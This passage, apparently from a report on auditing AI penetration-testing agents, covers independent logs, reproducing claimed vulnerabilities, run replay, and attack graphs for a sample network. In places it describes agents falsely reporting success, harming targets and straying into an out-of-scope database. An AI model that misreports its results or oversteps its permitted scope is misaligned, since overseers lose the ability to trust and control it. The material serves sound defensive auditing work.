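Comparing the record with independent telemetry worked much better. The researchers kept a second log outside the harness, covering all traffic with the model, every process started and every file changed. A program then looked for items that appeared in only one of the two logs. In a test with rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm about fabricated or altered items on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. OWASP's *APTS*, a standard for autonomous penetration testing, covers isolation of the audit trail.

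The second log needs to cover the machines as well as the model. In a further experiment, the researchers changed a failed software test into a passed one before the result reached the model or the harness's record. The log of model traffic therefore also showed a pass. The process log revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it recorded the test program's exit code. In the example network, the corresponding evidence about F would come from F's own operating system and from the network device between W and F.

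These results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the logs of a 16-hour penetration test across several machines would be harder to reconcile. The process log recorded only each program's exit code, not its full output. Whoever runs the second log could also falsify it. The researchers checked theirs against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all matched, but not every provider keeps such copies.

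### Reproducing a reported vulnerability

A tester can check some claims in a record directly. If the agent reports that e3 gives access to F, the tester can restore copies of W and F to a clean snapshot and rerun the saved commands. A clean snapshot matters because an earlier action may have weakened F, in which case the agent is reporting damage it caused.

Getting the same signal again isn't enough to confirm a finding. When ARTEMIS falsely reported default passwords, the server would have returned the same success code on every attempt. A tester could have caught the mistake with a negative control, which is an input that should fail, such as a deliberately wrong password. A second check is to run the attack against a version of the software with the vulnerability fixed, where it should also fail.

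In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) applied both checks to 102 public vulnerability reproductions made with language models. Of 30 cases that gave a signal and had a usable fixed version, 20 gave the same signal on the fixed version. Of 19 cases tried with harmless input, 7 still reported success. In one, the script crashed the program by misusing it in a way that would crash any version. Only two cases had passed every check, although Chen had not yet run every check on every case. The work is exploratory and nearly all of these cases come from one collection, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. They are still a good reason not to accept an agent's success message as proof.

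The agent shouldn't run the final check itself. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), a server tries each of the agent's candidate inputs in a fresh, isolated copy of the software with no network access, and a separate program reruns all the saved inputs after the session. Dos Santos proposes that every claim in a report cite a receipt, meaning the raw output together with its target, action, time and hash. A procedure outside the model would then decide whether the receipt supports the claim, and agreement from another language model wouldn't count as support.

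### Replaying a run

An auditor can test whether F is vulnerable by repeating the saved commands. Running the agent again instead tests what the agent tends to do, and the second run will rarely match the first. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Setting the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness, to zero should in theory remove it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a measurement by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which running one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. The answers vary because the load on the server changes how it groups requests, which slightly changes the arithmetic. Special software can prevent this, but only while the hardware and software versions stay the same.

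Small differences grow over a long run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues show in *Agentic Security* (2026) that if a run contains L decisions, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way again, the probability that two runs match throughout is at most κ^L. With 200 decisions and a κ of 0.99, the limit is 13%. Two customers of their penetration-testing platform had complained that repeat scans of unchanged code gave different numbers of findings.

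Replaying a recording avoids this problem because it doesn't call the model again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) saves every model reply and tool result and feeds them back in the original order. The replays were identical across 20 repetitions, though the six failures replayed used simulated model calls. The method can also run new code against part of the recording. The owner of the example network could use this to check whether a new rule would have stopped the agent's request to connect to D. But if the new code leads the agent to make a request that isn't in the recording, the replay has no reply to return. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) advises setting a rule for such cases beforehand.

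A recorded replay can't show whether the model would make the same choice again. To test that, the owner has to run the agent repeatedly from the same starting state. A few clean runs prove little, because an agent that attacks D in 10% of its runs will get through ten runs without doing so about 35% of the time. Sardianos and colleagues recommend saving the model version, sampling settings, random seed and all tool responses, which makes the comparison fairer, but the model may no longer be available in the same form. *NovaFabric* (2026) treats repeating a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment.

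### Storage, secrets and retention

Hashing takes little time or storage. The system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built needs about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, so all 17,613 actions at Hugging Face would have fitted into about 9 megabytes. Their test entries were short, though, and full tool outputs, model traffic and system telemetry take far more space. The outside log that Dai and colleagues kept needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and 2.78 times as much in the form they stored it. *AgentSight* saves space by keeping only system events from the agent's own processes and their descendants, and it slowed three coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%.

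The log's contents are a bigger problem than its size. A log of a successful penetration test can hold working passwords and the commands that got the agent in, along with customer records if the agent reached D. Anyone who steals the log has most of what they need to repeat the attack. Deleting sensitive entries would break the hash chain, so Bindschaedler and colleagues put only a hash of each entry's contents in the chain and store the contents separately. They encrypt each entry with a different key, so an auditor can be given keys to only the entries they need. The operator can later destroy the keys, or clear the encrypted contents as Kodathala does, and auditors can still verify the chain. Whether either method satisfies a legal duty to erase personal data depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining details reveal. Both methods also destroy evidence, because an auditor can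 then establish that the agent queried D on Tuesday but not whose records it read.

Short retention protects privacy, but investigations often start late. Services Australia heard of the access to its portal twelve weeks after it happened, and an organisation that deletes network logs after 60 days would by then have deleted its logs from that day. One compromise is to delete full outputs early and keep connection records, approvals and hashes for much longer. Zhao suggests limiting the independent record to the fields that the audit rule needs. For the example network, those could be the time, source, destination and agent identifier for every connection into D, which are enough to tell e2 from e4 without storing customer data.

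## How attack graphs are built and read

Connection records can show which route the agent took into D. To work out which other routes it could have taken, and how the owner could have closed them all, the auditor needs a model of the network. An attack graph links the conditions in a network, such as control of a machine, to the exploits they allow and the new conditions those exploits create. An attack path is one chain of steps through the graph from a starting position to a goal.

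The graph also gives a reviewer less to read. An agent might run hundreds of commands on the example network, but only the few that give it control of W, F or D correspond to steps in the graph.

### Attack trees

An attack tree is a simpler model of the same kind. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a thief who wants to open a safe. The goal is at the root, and the ways to achieve it branch off below: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so it is easy to open later. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. An AND node needs all its branches. To eavesdrop on the combination, the thief must listen to the owner and also get the owner to say it. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) traces these models back to Weiss's threat trees.

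An attack tree for D looks like this:

- Control D (OR)
  - Go straight from W (AND): e1, e2
  - Go through F (AND): e1, e3, e4

An analyst marks each exploit as possible or impossible and works upwards. If the owner fixes e2, an attacker can no longer go straight from W to D but can still go through F, so D is still at risk. The analyst can calculate effort the same way. An AND node requires the total effort of its branches, and an OR node requires the effort of its easiest branch. Suppose e1 takes a tester four hours, e2 ten, e3 two and e4 three. Going straight from W then takes 14 hours and going through F takes nine, so the route with more steps is easier.

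People usually build attack trees by hand. Schneier advises listing every attack one can think of, giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this, possibly for months. He accepts that the result may still miss an attack. Trees also contain duplicates. Here e1 appears twice, and in a larger network whole branches would. In a graph, different routes can share a node, and software can generate the graph from data about the network.

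### Graphs of attack states

*A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) proposed a graph in which each node is a stage of an attack. The node records which machines the attacker has reached, with what privileges, and what the attacker has changed so far. Each edge is a single action by the attacker or by someone who unknowingly helps.

Their method needs three inputs. Attack templates describe generic steps and their conditions, a configuration file describes the network, and an attacker profile lists what the attacker starts with, such as skills, tools or physical access to a machine. The program can work backwards from a goal. It looks for templates that end in the goal, fills in the machines and users that meet their conditions, and adds the state that must come before each step. It repeats this until it reaches a state the attacker starts in.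 For the example network, it would begin with control of D, match e2 and e4, add the states in which the attacker controls W or F, and continue back to the outside.

The output is a graph in which each edge can have a cost or a probability of success. Phillips and Swiler had not yet generated one of realistic size. They also warned that the templates and the configuration file would be very useful to an attacker who stole them. The graph would be very useful to an attacker too.

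Sheyner and colleagues generated attack graphs by model checking, a technique for testing whether a system can ever break a stated rule. Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, reprint their paper. The inputs are a model of the network, a list of exploits with their conditions and effects, and a rule. For the example network, the rule could be:

AG(¬ attacker controls D)

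AG means "in every state the system can reach" and ¬ means "not". The program finds every state the attacker can reach, then keeps only those from which the attacker can still break the rule, along with the exploits that connect them. An ordinary model checker stops after finding one way to break the rule, but this one returns all of them as a graph. The researchers proved that the graph contains every attack in the model that breaks the rule, and that every state in it belongs to at least one such attack. They can also limit the graph to attacks that an intrusion detection system would miss, which helps a defender decide where to put another detector.

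The example network has three yes-or-no conditions, one each for whether the attacker controls W, F and D. That allows 2³ = 8 states, but only five are reachable because the attacker has to take W first.

| Machines the attacker controls | Exploits that would gain another machine |
|---|---|
| None | e1 |
| W | e2, e3 |
| W and F | e2, e4 |
| W and D | e3 |
| W, F and D | None |

Three sequences in this graph end as soon as the attacker gets D: (e1, e2), (e1, e3, e4) and (e1, e3, e2). In the last one, the attacker also gets F, which doesn't help it get D. An agent could easily do this while exploring.

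Each extra condition can double the number of states, so n yes-or-no conditions can produce up to 2ⁿ states. If an attacker could exploit any of 20 machines directly from outside, they could control any combination of them, which makes 1,048,576 states. Machines irrelevant to the goal add states too. Suppose W can also reach a printer that gives no access to other machines. The attacker can still get D after taking the printer, so each of the four states after e1 now has a version with the printer and one without, and the graph grows from five states to nine.

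Even small networks can produce very large attack graphs. In one of Sheyner and colleagues' tests, a network of five machines and eight exploits needed 229 yes-or-no conditions, which allow about 10⁶⁹ states. Nearly all of these states were irrelevant or unreachable, but the graph still had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to produce. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) reports that the same tool produced a graph with 10 million edges for ten machines with five vulnerabilities each.

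### Assuming that attackers never lose ground

Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002), in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, avoid this growth by assuming that an attacker never loses a privilege and that no exploit undoes the conditions another one needs. They call this monotonicity. If this holds, the order of the attacker's steps doesn't affect what the attacker can eventually reach, so the program can keep adding to one list of conditions instead of storing every combination of them.

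The program takes as input the conditions that hold at the start and a list of exploits, with the conditions each exploit needs and creates. In each round, it applies every exploit whose required conditions hold when the round begins. In the example, it applies e1 in round one, which adds control of W. In round two it applies e2 and e3, which add control of D and F. In round three it applies e4, which adds no new condition but gives another way to get control of D. The program labels each condition in the output with every exploit that can produce it and the round in which that exploit first applied. It can then search backwards from a goal to find an attack, or to find every exploit that could contribute to one.

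With |A| conditions and |E| exploits, the running time is at most proportional to |A|² × |E|, because the list can grow at most |A| times and each round takes at most |A| × |E| steps. For the 20 machines that an attacker can exploit from outside, with one condition and one exploit each, the limit is 20² × 20 = 8,000 steps, compared with more than a million states. Sheyner and colleagues' test with 229 conditions would need at most 229 nodes.

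The backward search also removes the printer, because D doesn't depend on it. In an example with three machines, Ammann and colleagues started with 30 possible exploits and found that only eight could help the attacker reach the goal. These eight formed three chains.

### MulVAL's facts and rules

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) makes the same assumption and expresses the analysis in logic. MulVAL takes in facts about the network, including the vulnerabilities a scanner finds on each machine, the connections firewalls allow, the users' accounts and a policy stating who may access which data. It combines these facts with general rules about how attacks work. The 2005 version had 24 rules. A new vulnerability of a familiar type can be added to the database as a fact without changing the rules.

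The example network needs these facts, in a simplified form of MulVAL's notation:

```
controls(outside).
reaches(outside, w).     reaches(w, d).
reaches(w, f).           reaches(f, d).
exploit(e1, outside, w). exploit(e2, w, d).
exploit(e3, w, f).       exploit(e4, f, d).
outOfScope(d).
```

It also needs two rules. The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". Capital letters stand for any machine or exploit.

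```
controls(T)  :- controls(S), reaches(S, T), exploit(X, S, T).
violation(T) :- controls(T), outOfScope(T).
```

Under the first rule, an attacker who controls a source S also controls a target T if S can reach T and an exploit works from S against T. The program applies the rules until they produce nothing new.

| Step | Exploit | Facts it uses | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e1 | controls(outside), reaches(outside, w) | controls(w) |
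| 2 | e2 | controls(w), reaches(w, d) | controls(d) |
| 3 | e3 | controls(w), reaches(w, f) | controls(f) |
| 4 | e4 | controls(f), reaches(f, d) | controls(d), by another route |
| 5 | None | controls(d), outOfScope(d) | violation(d) |

An outsider can therefore reach D and break the scope. To find the attack paths, a reader starts at controls(d) and works back. Step e2 depends on control of W, which depends on e1, so one path is e1, e2. Step e4 depends on control of F, which depends on e3 and then on e1, so the other path is e1, e3, e4. The sequence e1, e3, e2 isn't a separate path, because e2 doesn't depend on e3. An auditor who finds that sequence in an action log can match it to the path e1, e2 and treat e3 as a separate step.

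MulVAL's policy lists what is permitted and treats everything else as a violation. This is safer than listing forbidden machines, because a machine that someone forgot to list is off limits by default.

The original MulVAL could report a violation and trace how it came about, but it could not draw the whole graph. Ou and colleagues added this in 2006 with the logical attack graph, which has one kind of node for facts and another for applications of a rule. A rule application is an AND node because it needs all of its facts, and a fact that several applications support is an OR node. The result is an attack tree whose branches can share nodes. Ou and colleagues write that a state graph illustrates "how the attack can happen" and a logical one "why the attack can happen". An auditor can see what made an attack on D possible by reading the edges, without comparing successive snapshots of the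 network.

The graph's size grows only polynomially with the number of machines, N. The researchers estimate that Ammann and colleagues' limit could mean running time proportional to N⁶, though they call this very conservative. Their own method takes time proportional to N² if looking up a stored fact takes constant time, and in tests on up to 1,000 machines its running time grew between N² and N³. Doubling the number of machines multiplies N² by four and N⁶ by 64. The 2005 analysis, which doesn't draw the graph, took 3.85 seconds for 1,000 machines and 15.8 seconds for 2,000.

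Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL on a real network with about 700 users. The scanner found four vulnerabilities on the workstations, but only one let an outsider break the policy. Exploiting the other three required an account on the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone who had one. They fixed only the vulnerability that outsiders could use, which avoided restarting machines that had been running for months.

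Researchers can add new facts and rules to cover other kinds of systems. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) added AI agents, their tools and the channels between them, and produced graphs for a trip planner and an automatic email responder. A network's owner could add a security agent to the graph in the same way, as another component that an intruder might take over.

### Choosing which exploits to remove

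The owner of the example network can also use the graph to decide what to fix. A cut set is a set of exploits whose removal leaves no path to the goal, and it is minimal if every exploit in it is necessary. To protect D, a cut set must include at least one exploit from each of the two paths, {e1, e2} and {e1, e3, e4}. The minimal cut sets are therefore {e1}, {e2, e3} and {e2, e4}.

| Minimal cut set | Why D is safe | What the tester can still attack |
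|---|---|---|
| {e1} | Nobody outside can take W | Nothing |
| {e2, e3} | W leads to neither D nor F | W |
| {e2, e4} | Neither W nor F leads to D | W and F |

Removing e1 is the smallest change, but it would also end the penetration test. Only removing both e2 and e4 protects D and leaves the tester free to attack everything in scope. If an auditor later finds that the agent attacked D, the table also shows what the owner could have done beforehand, and that fixing e2 alone would not have been enough.

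It is easy to check whether a set of removed exploits is minimal by putting each one back in turn and seeing whether a path reappears. Finding the smallest set in a large graph is much harder. Sheyner and Wing note in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* that this problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. They treat it as a "hitting set" problem, the search for the fewest items that include at least one from every group, and use standard methods that give approximate answers.

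Administrators remove exploits indirectly, by installing an update, closing a connection or deleting an account, and one such change can disable several exploits. *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs* therefore looks for the cheapest changes to the network's starting conditions. Blocking all traffic into D is one option, but if the website on W needs the database on D, the owner has to fix the vulnerabilities instead.

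### Testing the graph against real attackers

All of these methods assume that the facts are right. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with what human attackers achieved. They set up networks for eight invented organisations, with 199 machines in total, and scanned them for vulnerabilities. Two teams of security specialists from the Swedish defence research agency and armed forces then attacked the networks for 48 hours with publicly available tools. The teams took full control of 40 machines.

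| MulVAL's prediction of full control | Machines the teams took | Machines the teams didn't take |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 |

The teams compromised 8% of the machines that MulVAL rated as possible to compromise and 29% of those it rated as impossible. The 74 machines that it rated as possible but no team compromised (top row) are weak evidence against the tool, because a team may have run out of time or not tried the right attack. MulVAL was clearly wrong about the 34 machines that it rated as impossible but the teams compromised (bottom row).

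All 34 involved vulnerabilities the scanner had missed, and one of these accounted for 24 of the machines the teams took. When the researchers added the missing vulnerabilities by hand, MulVAL got only seven of the 34 right. For the other 27, it predicted that the attacker would gain an ordinary user's privileges, because it assumed that no attack from another machine gives full control immediately. Once the researchers corrected this assumption too, it predicted all 40 successes. But if predicting any level of access counts as predicting a success, the corrected analysis also flags the great majority of the machines the teams failed to take.

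The networks were unusual. Some machines had not been updated for a decade, and scripts simulated users who opened every attachment. Even so, if an attack graph shows no path to a machine, an auditor shouldn't conclude that an agent could not have attacked it.

Attack graphs built with newer scanners and rules can still omit vulnerabilities that an attack needs. Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, converted the output of three current scanners into MulVAL facts and used a language model to help write the rules. They tested the system on 54 web security exercises with known solutions. Every exercise produced a graph with a path to the goal, and half of the runs took less than 25 seconds. But the graph included every type of vulnerability the solution required in only 28 exercises. In the other 26, the graph reached the goal at least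 partly for the wrong reasons, and a reviewer could not have noticed this from the graph alone.

An attack graph describes the network at the time of the scan, so it can be out of date when an auditor reads it. MulVAL's scanner took about four minutes per machine in 2005, far longer than the analysis. When Ou and colleagues ran it on 33 machines around the world, four had not replied after 15 minutes. Security agents make the problem worse because they change the network as they work. If the agent creates an account on F during a test, a graph from the day before lacks any path that uses that account. An auditor should therefore keep the facts behind each graph, with the time of each scan, and rebuild the graph for the moment in question.

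**Unknown vulnerabilities.** Scanners can't report undiscovered vulnerabilities, but MulVAL can test what would happen if one existed. It adds an imaginary vulnerability to each program in turn and checks the policy again. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, testing one imaginary vulnerability at a time took 12 seconds, and testing every pair took 273 seconds. The test is useful for comparing defences. If the owner of the example network has fixed e2 and e4, W and F can still connect to D, so a single new vulnerability in D would reopen both paths. If the owner has blocked those connections instead, a vulnerability in D alone isn't enough to reopen the paths.

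MulVAL also leaves out some known vulnerabilities. In 2005 it could analyze 84% of those in a database for one operating system. It could not handle vulnerabilities that only leak or alter data, because the database didn't record which data they affected. This would matter for D, where an attacker might read customer records without controlling the machine.

**Actions that undo earlier gains.** Ammann and colleagues acknowledge that some exploits crash the service they attack, and that others close the vulnerability they used. They argue that these exceptions rarely matter, because an attacker who controls a machine can usually restart the service. They don't model a defender catching and removing the attacker, which is what a defensive agent tries to do. Suppose an intruder has used e3, and the agent cuts F off from the network. A graph that assumes attackers never lose their gains still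 shows the path through e4. This is acceptable for planning defences, since the graph overstates the attacker's options, but an auditor who wants to know whether the isolation worked needs a new graph without F's connections. That graph would show that the path e1, e2 is still open, so isolating F did not protect D.

Many attacks depend on someone opening an attachment or giving away a password. MulVAL lets an analyst label a user as "incompetent", meaning that attackers can deceive them, and Sommestad and Sandström used this label for their scripted users. Real people fall for some messages and not others, so a graph built with a yes-or-no label will either omit real attack paths or include unlikely ones.

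Some attacks work only at a particular moment. Phillips and Swiler give the example of an attacker who waits for a legitimate user to open a session and then takes it over. The states in their graphs can represent the order of these events, but MulVAL's facts don't include times. One of MulVAL's rules assumes that if an attacker tampers with a program, the program's owner might run it and give the attacker control. That could happen within a minute or after a month. An auditor checking a test that ended on Friday has to find out separately whether an attacker could have completed such a path by then.

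### Reading a large graph

An accurate attack graph is of little use to an auditor if it contains too many paths to read. Sommestad and Sandström's 199 machines produced 495,360 attack paths, which would take more than 4,100 hours to read at 30 seconds each. Logical graphs are compact, but even a small one can contain a huge number of paths. If an attack has ten stages and a choice of two exploits at each, the graph needs only 20 exploits but contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. When Ou and colleagues had MulVAL list every path separately, the number became unmanageable on a real network of only 20 machines.

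One way to shrink a large attack graph is to combine several nodes or edges into one, which is called aggregation. Ou and colleagues suggest treating machines with the same software and the same network position as a single machine, so that a network of 12,000 machines might shrink to 12 groups. They had not worked out exactly when this is safe. If one machine in a group of web servers has an extra connection to D, the merged graph will either omit that connection or show it for all of them. For an audit, the software should also keep a list of each group's members, since each log entry refers to a single machine.

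Phillips and Swiler propose collapsing steps that recur on many machines, such as the ways to go from an ordinary account to full control, into one edge that the reader can expand. Ammann, Pamula and colleagues, in *A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis*, organise the graph around machines and argue that analysts will find this more intuitive. Such a graph could show five ways to get from machine W to machine F as a single edge. That is enough to check whether an agent could have left its scope, but not to identify which vulnerability it used.

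A large graph can be easier to read as a matrix than as a drawing. In the matrix, a 1 means that an exploit leads from the machine in that row to the machine in that column.

| From | W | F | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column for D shows at once that the last step of any attack on D must come from W or F. A matrix has no crossing lines however many machines there are, but the reader has to jump between rows and columns to follow a path of several steps.

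Filtering removes parts of the graph that are irrelevant to the reader's question. The backward search that reduced 30 exploits to eight is a filter, and so is MulVAL's policy, which separates harmful access from access that the owner allows. In Stevanovic and Wachter's graphs, an average of 84% of the paths were unrelated to the vulnerabilities that the exercise required.

However, a filter designed for defence can mislead an auditor. A defender with little time may reasonably look only at the easiest paths. In the attack tree with costs, a ten-hour limit would keep the path through F and hide the direct path with e2. If the agent had used e2, the auditor's graph would omit its route. It is safer to start from the machines and connections in the action log, keep every path that includes them, and then remove the rest.

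Another question is whether analysts make better decisions with a graph than without one. Phillips and Swiler report that the security experts they consulted thought the approach could work well for large organisations, but expert opinion is weaker evidence than a test with readers. In such a test, one group of reviewers could see a network as a graph while another group sees the same network as a table of exploits. Both groups would then say whether an outsider can still reach D after the owner fixes e2. Comparing their shares of wrong answers would show whether the graph helps, and timing them would show whether reviewers could use it at the pace agents work.

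## Adding likelihoods and defences to the graph

The attack graph of the example network shows that the owner must remove both e2 and e4 to protect D while leaving W and F open to the tester. If the owner has time to fix only one this week, the graph doesn't show which to choose, because it treats an exploit that nearly always works the same as one that rarely does. A Bayesian attack graph adds a probability for each exploit, and an analyst can revise the results when evidence arrives, such as an alert from F.

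### Probabilities at AND and OR nodes

Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, treat each condition in the graph, such as control of F, as either true or false. Each condition has a table of its probability for every combination of the conditions that lead to it. At an AND node, the probability is zero if any of those conditions is missing, and otherwise it is the product of the exploits' probabilities:

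P = p₁ × p₂ × …

At an OR node, the attacker fails only if every available exploit fails:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) …

Suppose that e1 works with probability 0.8, e2 with 0.2, e3 with 0.5 and e4 with 0.6, each for an attacker who is already in a position to use it. Control of D is an OR node with this table:

| Machines the attacker controls | Chance of getting D |
|---|---|
| Neither W nor F | 0 |
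| W only | 0.2 |
| F only (impossible here, since F is reached through W) | 0.6 |
| W and F | 1 − (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.68 |

An attacker starting outside first needs W. From there e2 fails with probability 0.8, and the route through F works with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The overall chance of reaching D is therefore:

P(D) = 0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.5 × 0.6)] = 0.352

Blocking e2 lowers this to 0.24, and blocking either e3 or e4 lowers it to 0.16. An owner who can fix only one of the three should choose e4, because blocking it protects D as much as blocking e3 does and still lets the tester attack F.

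Both paths depend on e1, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. The direct path has a probability of 0.16 and the path through F has 0.24, and treating them as independent gives 1 − (0.84 × 0.76) = 0.3616, which is too high. The error is small here but grows as more paths share a step. With ten separate exploits from W to D, each working with probability 0.2, the same calculation gives 0.83, even though the attacker must first take W, which has only a 0.8 chance of success.

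Large graphs need more efficient methods. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues calculate in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) that a complete table for 40 yes-or-no conditions would fill 8,192 gigabytes. They group related conditions into clusters so that they can calculate exact probabilities for graphs with hundreds of nodes. Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel simulate attacks instead, in *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021). For the example network, a program would randomly determine whether each exploit works, record which machines the attacker gets, and repeat. About 352 out of 1,000 simulated attacks would reach D.

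Simulation also makes it easy to see how evidence changes the probabilities. Suppose investigators prove that an attacker controls F. The program keeps only the simulated attacks in which F fell, about 400 of them. About 272 of those reach D, so the chance of reaching D rises from 0.352 to 0.68. This approach wastes most of the simulations when the evidence is improbable, so Matthews and colleagues recommend a method that fixes the evidence in advance and weights each simulation by how well it fits the evidence. They ran it on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

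The same calculation works backwards. If the owner finds D compromised, the chance that the attacker also took F rises from 0.4 to 0.77. This higher probability is a good reason for an auditor to examine F first, but it can't replace evidence from F itself.

Muñoz-González and colleagues assume in their model that all attackers have the same skill, that success on one machine doesn't change the odds on another, and that the odds stay constant during an attack. Security agents fit these assumptions badly because they retry and learn from failure. If e2 has a 0.2 chance of working on each attempt, and attempts are independent, an agent that tries ten times succeeds with probability 0.89. The graph should therefore record whether 0.2 applies to one attempt or a whole test.

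### Severity scores are not probabilities

No public database gives the probability that e2 will work on a particular network, so many researchers have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) instead, which rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The simplest way to turn a score into a probability is to divide it by ten. Poolsappasit and colleagues base their estimates on CVSS metrics. Muñoz-González and colleagues also derive probabilities from CVSS, though they acknowledge that the scores don't measure the chance of a successful attack and say that nothing better was available.

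The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". NVD staff assume the worst when details are missing, so a vulnerability that a vendor announces without explanation gets 10.0. If that happened to e2, dividing the score by ten would treat e2 as certain to work and raise the chance of reaching D from 0.352 to 0.8, only because details were missing. CERT/CC (2022), a vulnerability coordination centre, makes the more basic criticism that the elements of a CVSS score are rankings, such as low and high, and that nothing justifies doing arithmetic with them.

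Exploitation data confirm that a high score doesn't mean a high probability. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the scores that 38,368 vulnerabilities published in 2025 had 30 days after publication. Of these, 3,743 scored exactly 9.8. Over the following 180 days, CISA added six of them to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The catalogue is incomplete, but missing entries can't plausibly explain the gap between six and the roughly 3,670 expected if 9.8 meant a 98% probability of exploitation.

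One reply is to use a score that is a probability. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), from the same organisation as CVSS, uses machine learning to estimate each day how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited in the next 30 days. More precisely, according to the US health agency CMS, it estimates the chance that anyone will observe an exploitation attempt. CERT/CC found that in version 2, an observed attempt meant that a detection rule had fired on a network belonging to a customer of one of two security companies, and that only about 10% of catalogued vulnerabilities had such a rule. *FORGE* (2026) adds that EPSS takes into account whether exploit code exists without checking that it works.

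The attack graph needs the chance that e2 works for someone who already controls W and tries it, but EPSS doesn't estimate this. If D runs an obscure database that few attackers target, e2 could have an EPSS score near zero and still work every time. EPSS is more useful for predicting which vulnerabilities strangers will try, though even there its record is mixed.

| Vulnerabilities published | Later added to CISA's catalogue | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS |
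|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

In this comparison by Martinuz and Ceravolo, each system could select only 5% of the vulnerabilities. CVSS could have caught at most nine of the later additions in 2025, however its ties were broken, so tie-breaking does not explain the advantage of EPSS in that period. In early 2026, breaking ties differently could have reversed the result. Even combined, the two systems missed more than half of the later additions in each period.

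Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, concluding that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation. Fewer than 20% of the known exploited vulnerabilities they studied had ever scored above 0.5 on EPSS before CISA listed them. But a low score can still be correct for a vulnerability that is later exploited. If 1,000 vulnerabilities each have a 2% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 20, and a perfect forecaster would have given all 20 a score of 0.02. A fair test is whether attackers exploit about 2% of the vulnerabilities that score 0.02, which counting scores above 0.5 doesn't measure.

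The current version of EPSS may do better. Version 5 replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026, after the period that Martinuz and Ceravolo studied. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, an announcement by Empirical Security, which builds the model, reports a ranking score of 0.633 for version 5, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Mell and Spring (2025) point out in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* that earlier versions give scores that are too low to vulnerabilities attackers have already used, because their design does not account for past exploitation. They recommend against using EPSS alone and propose combining it with lists of known exploited vulnerabilities and a new estimate of past exploitation, whose error is unknown.

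Another reply is to replace the number with a decision tree, as Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) does. In CISA's version, the user answers whether attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack and how much harm would follow. The answers lead to one of four recommendations, from tracking the vulnerability to acting immediately. Different users can answer different questions, and *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) notes that software vendors consider the impact on customers while operators consider whether attackers can reach the system. An auditor can check each answer against evidence, which is harder with a score from a machine-learning model. But recommendations can't be multiplied along a path, so SSVC can't produce a figure such as 0.352.

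In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) replace probability with effort, which they calculate from the messages, text and money an agent used. An auditor can measure effort from a log, though a better agent might need far less on the same path.

### Ranges and sensitivity

The owner can also measure how often e2 works by running an agent repeatedly against a copy of the network. If e2 works in 4 of 20 runs, the best estimate is 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.42. The chance of reaching D is then between about 0.29 and 0.47, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting 0.352.

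Matthews and colleagues propose a quick way to find which estimates matter most. They calculate the chance of reaching the goal with an exploit certain to work, then with it impossible, and subtract:

sensitivity = P(D | exploit works) − P(D | exploit fails)

| Exploit | P(D) if it works | P(D) if it fails | Sensitivity | Reduction in P(D) from blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.352 |
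| e2 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.112 |
| e3 | 0.544 | 0.16 | 0.384 | 0.192 |
| e4 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.192 |

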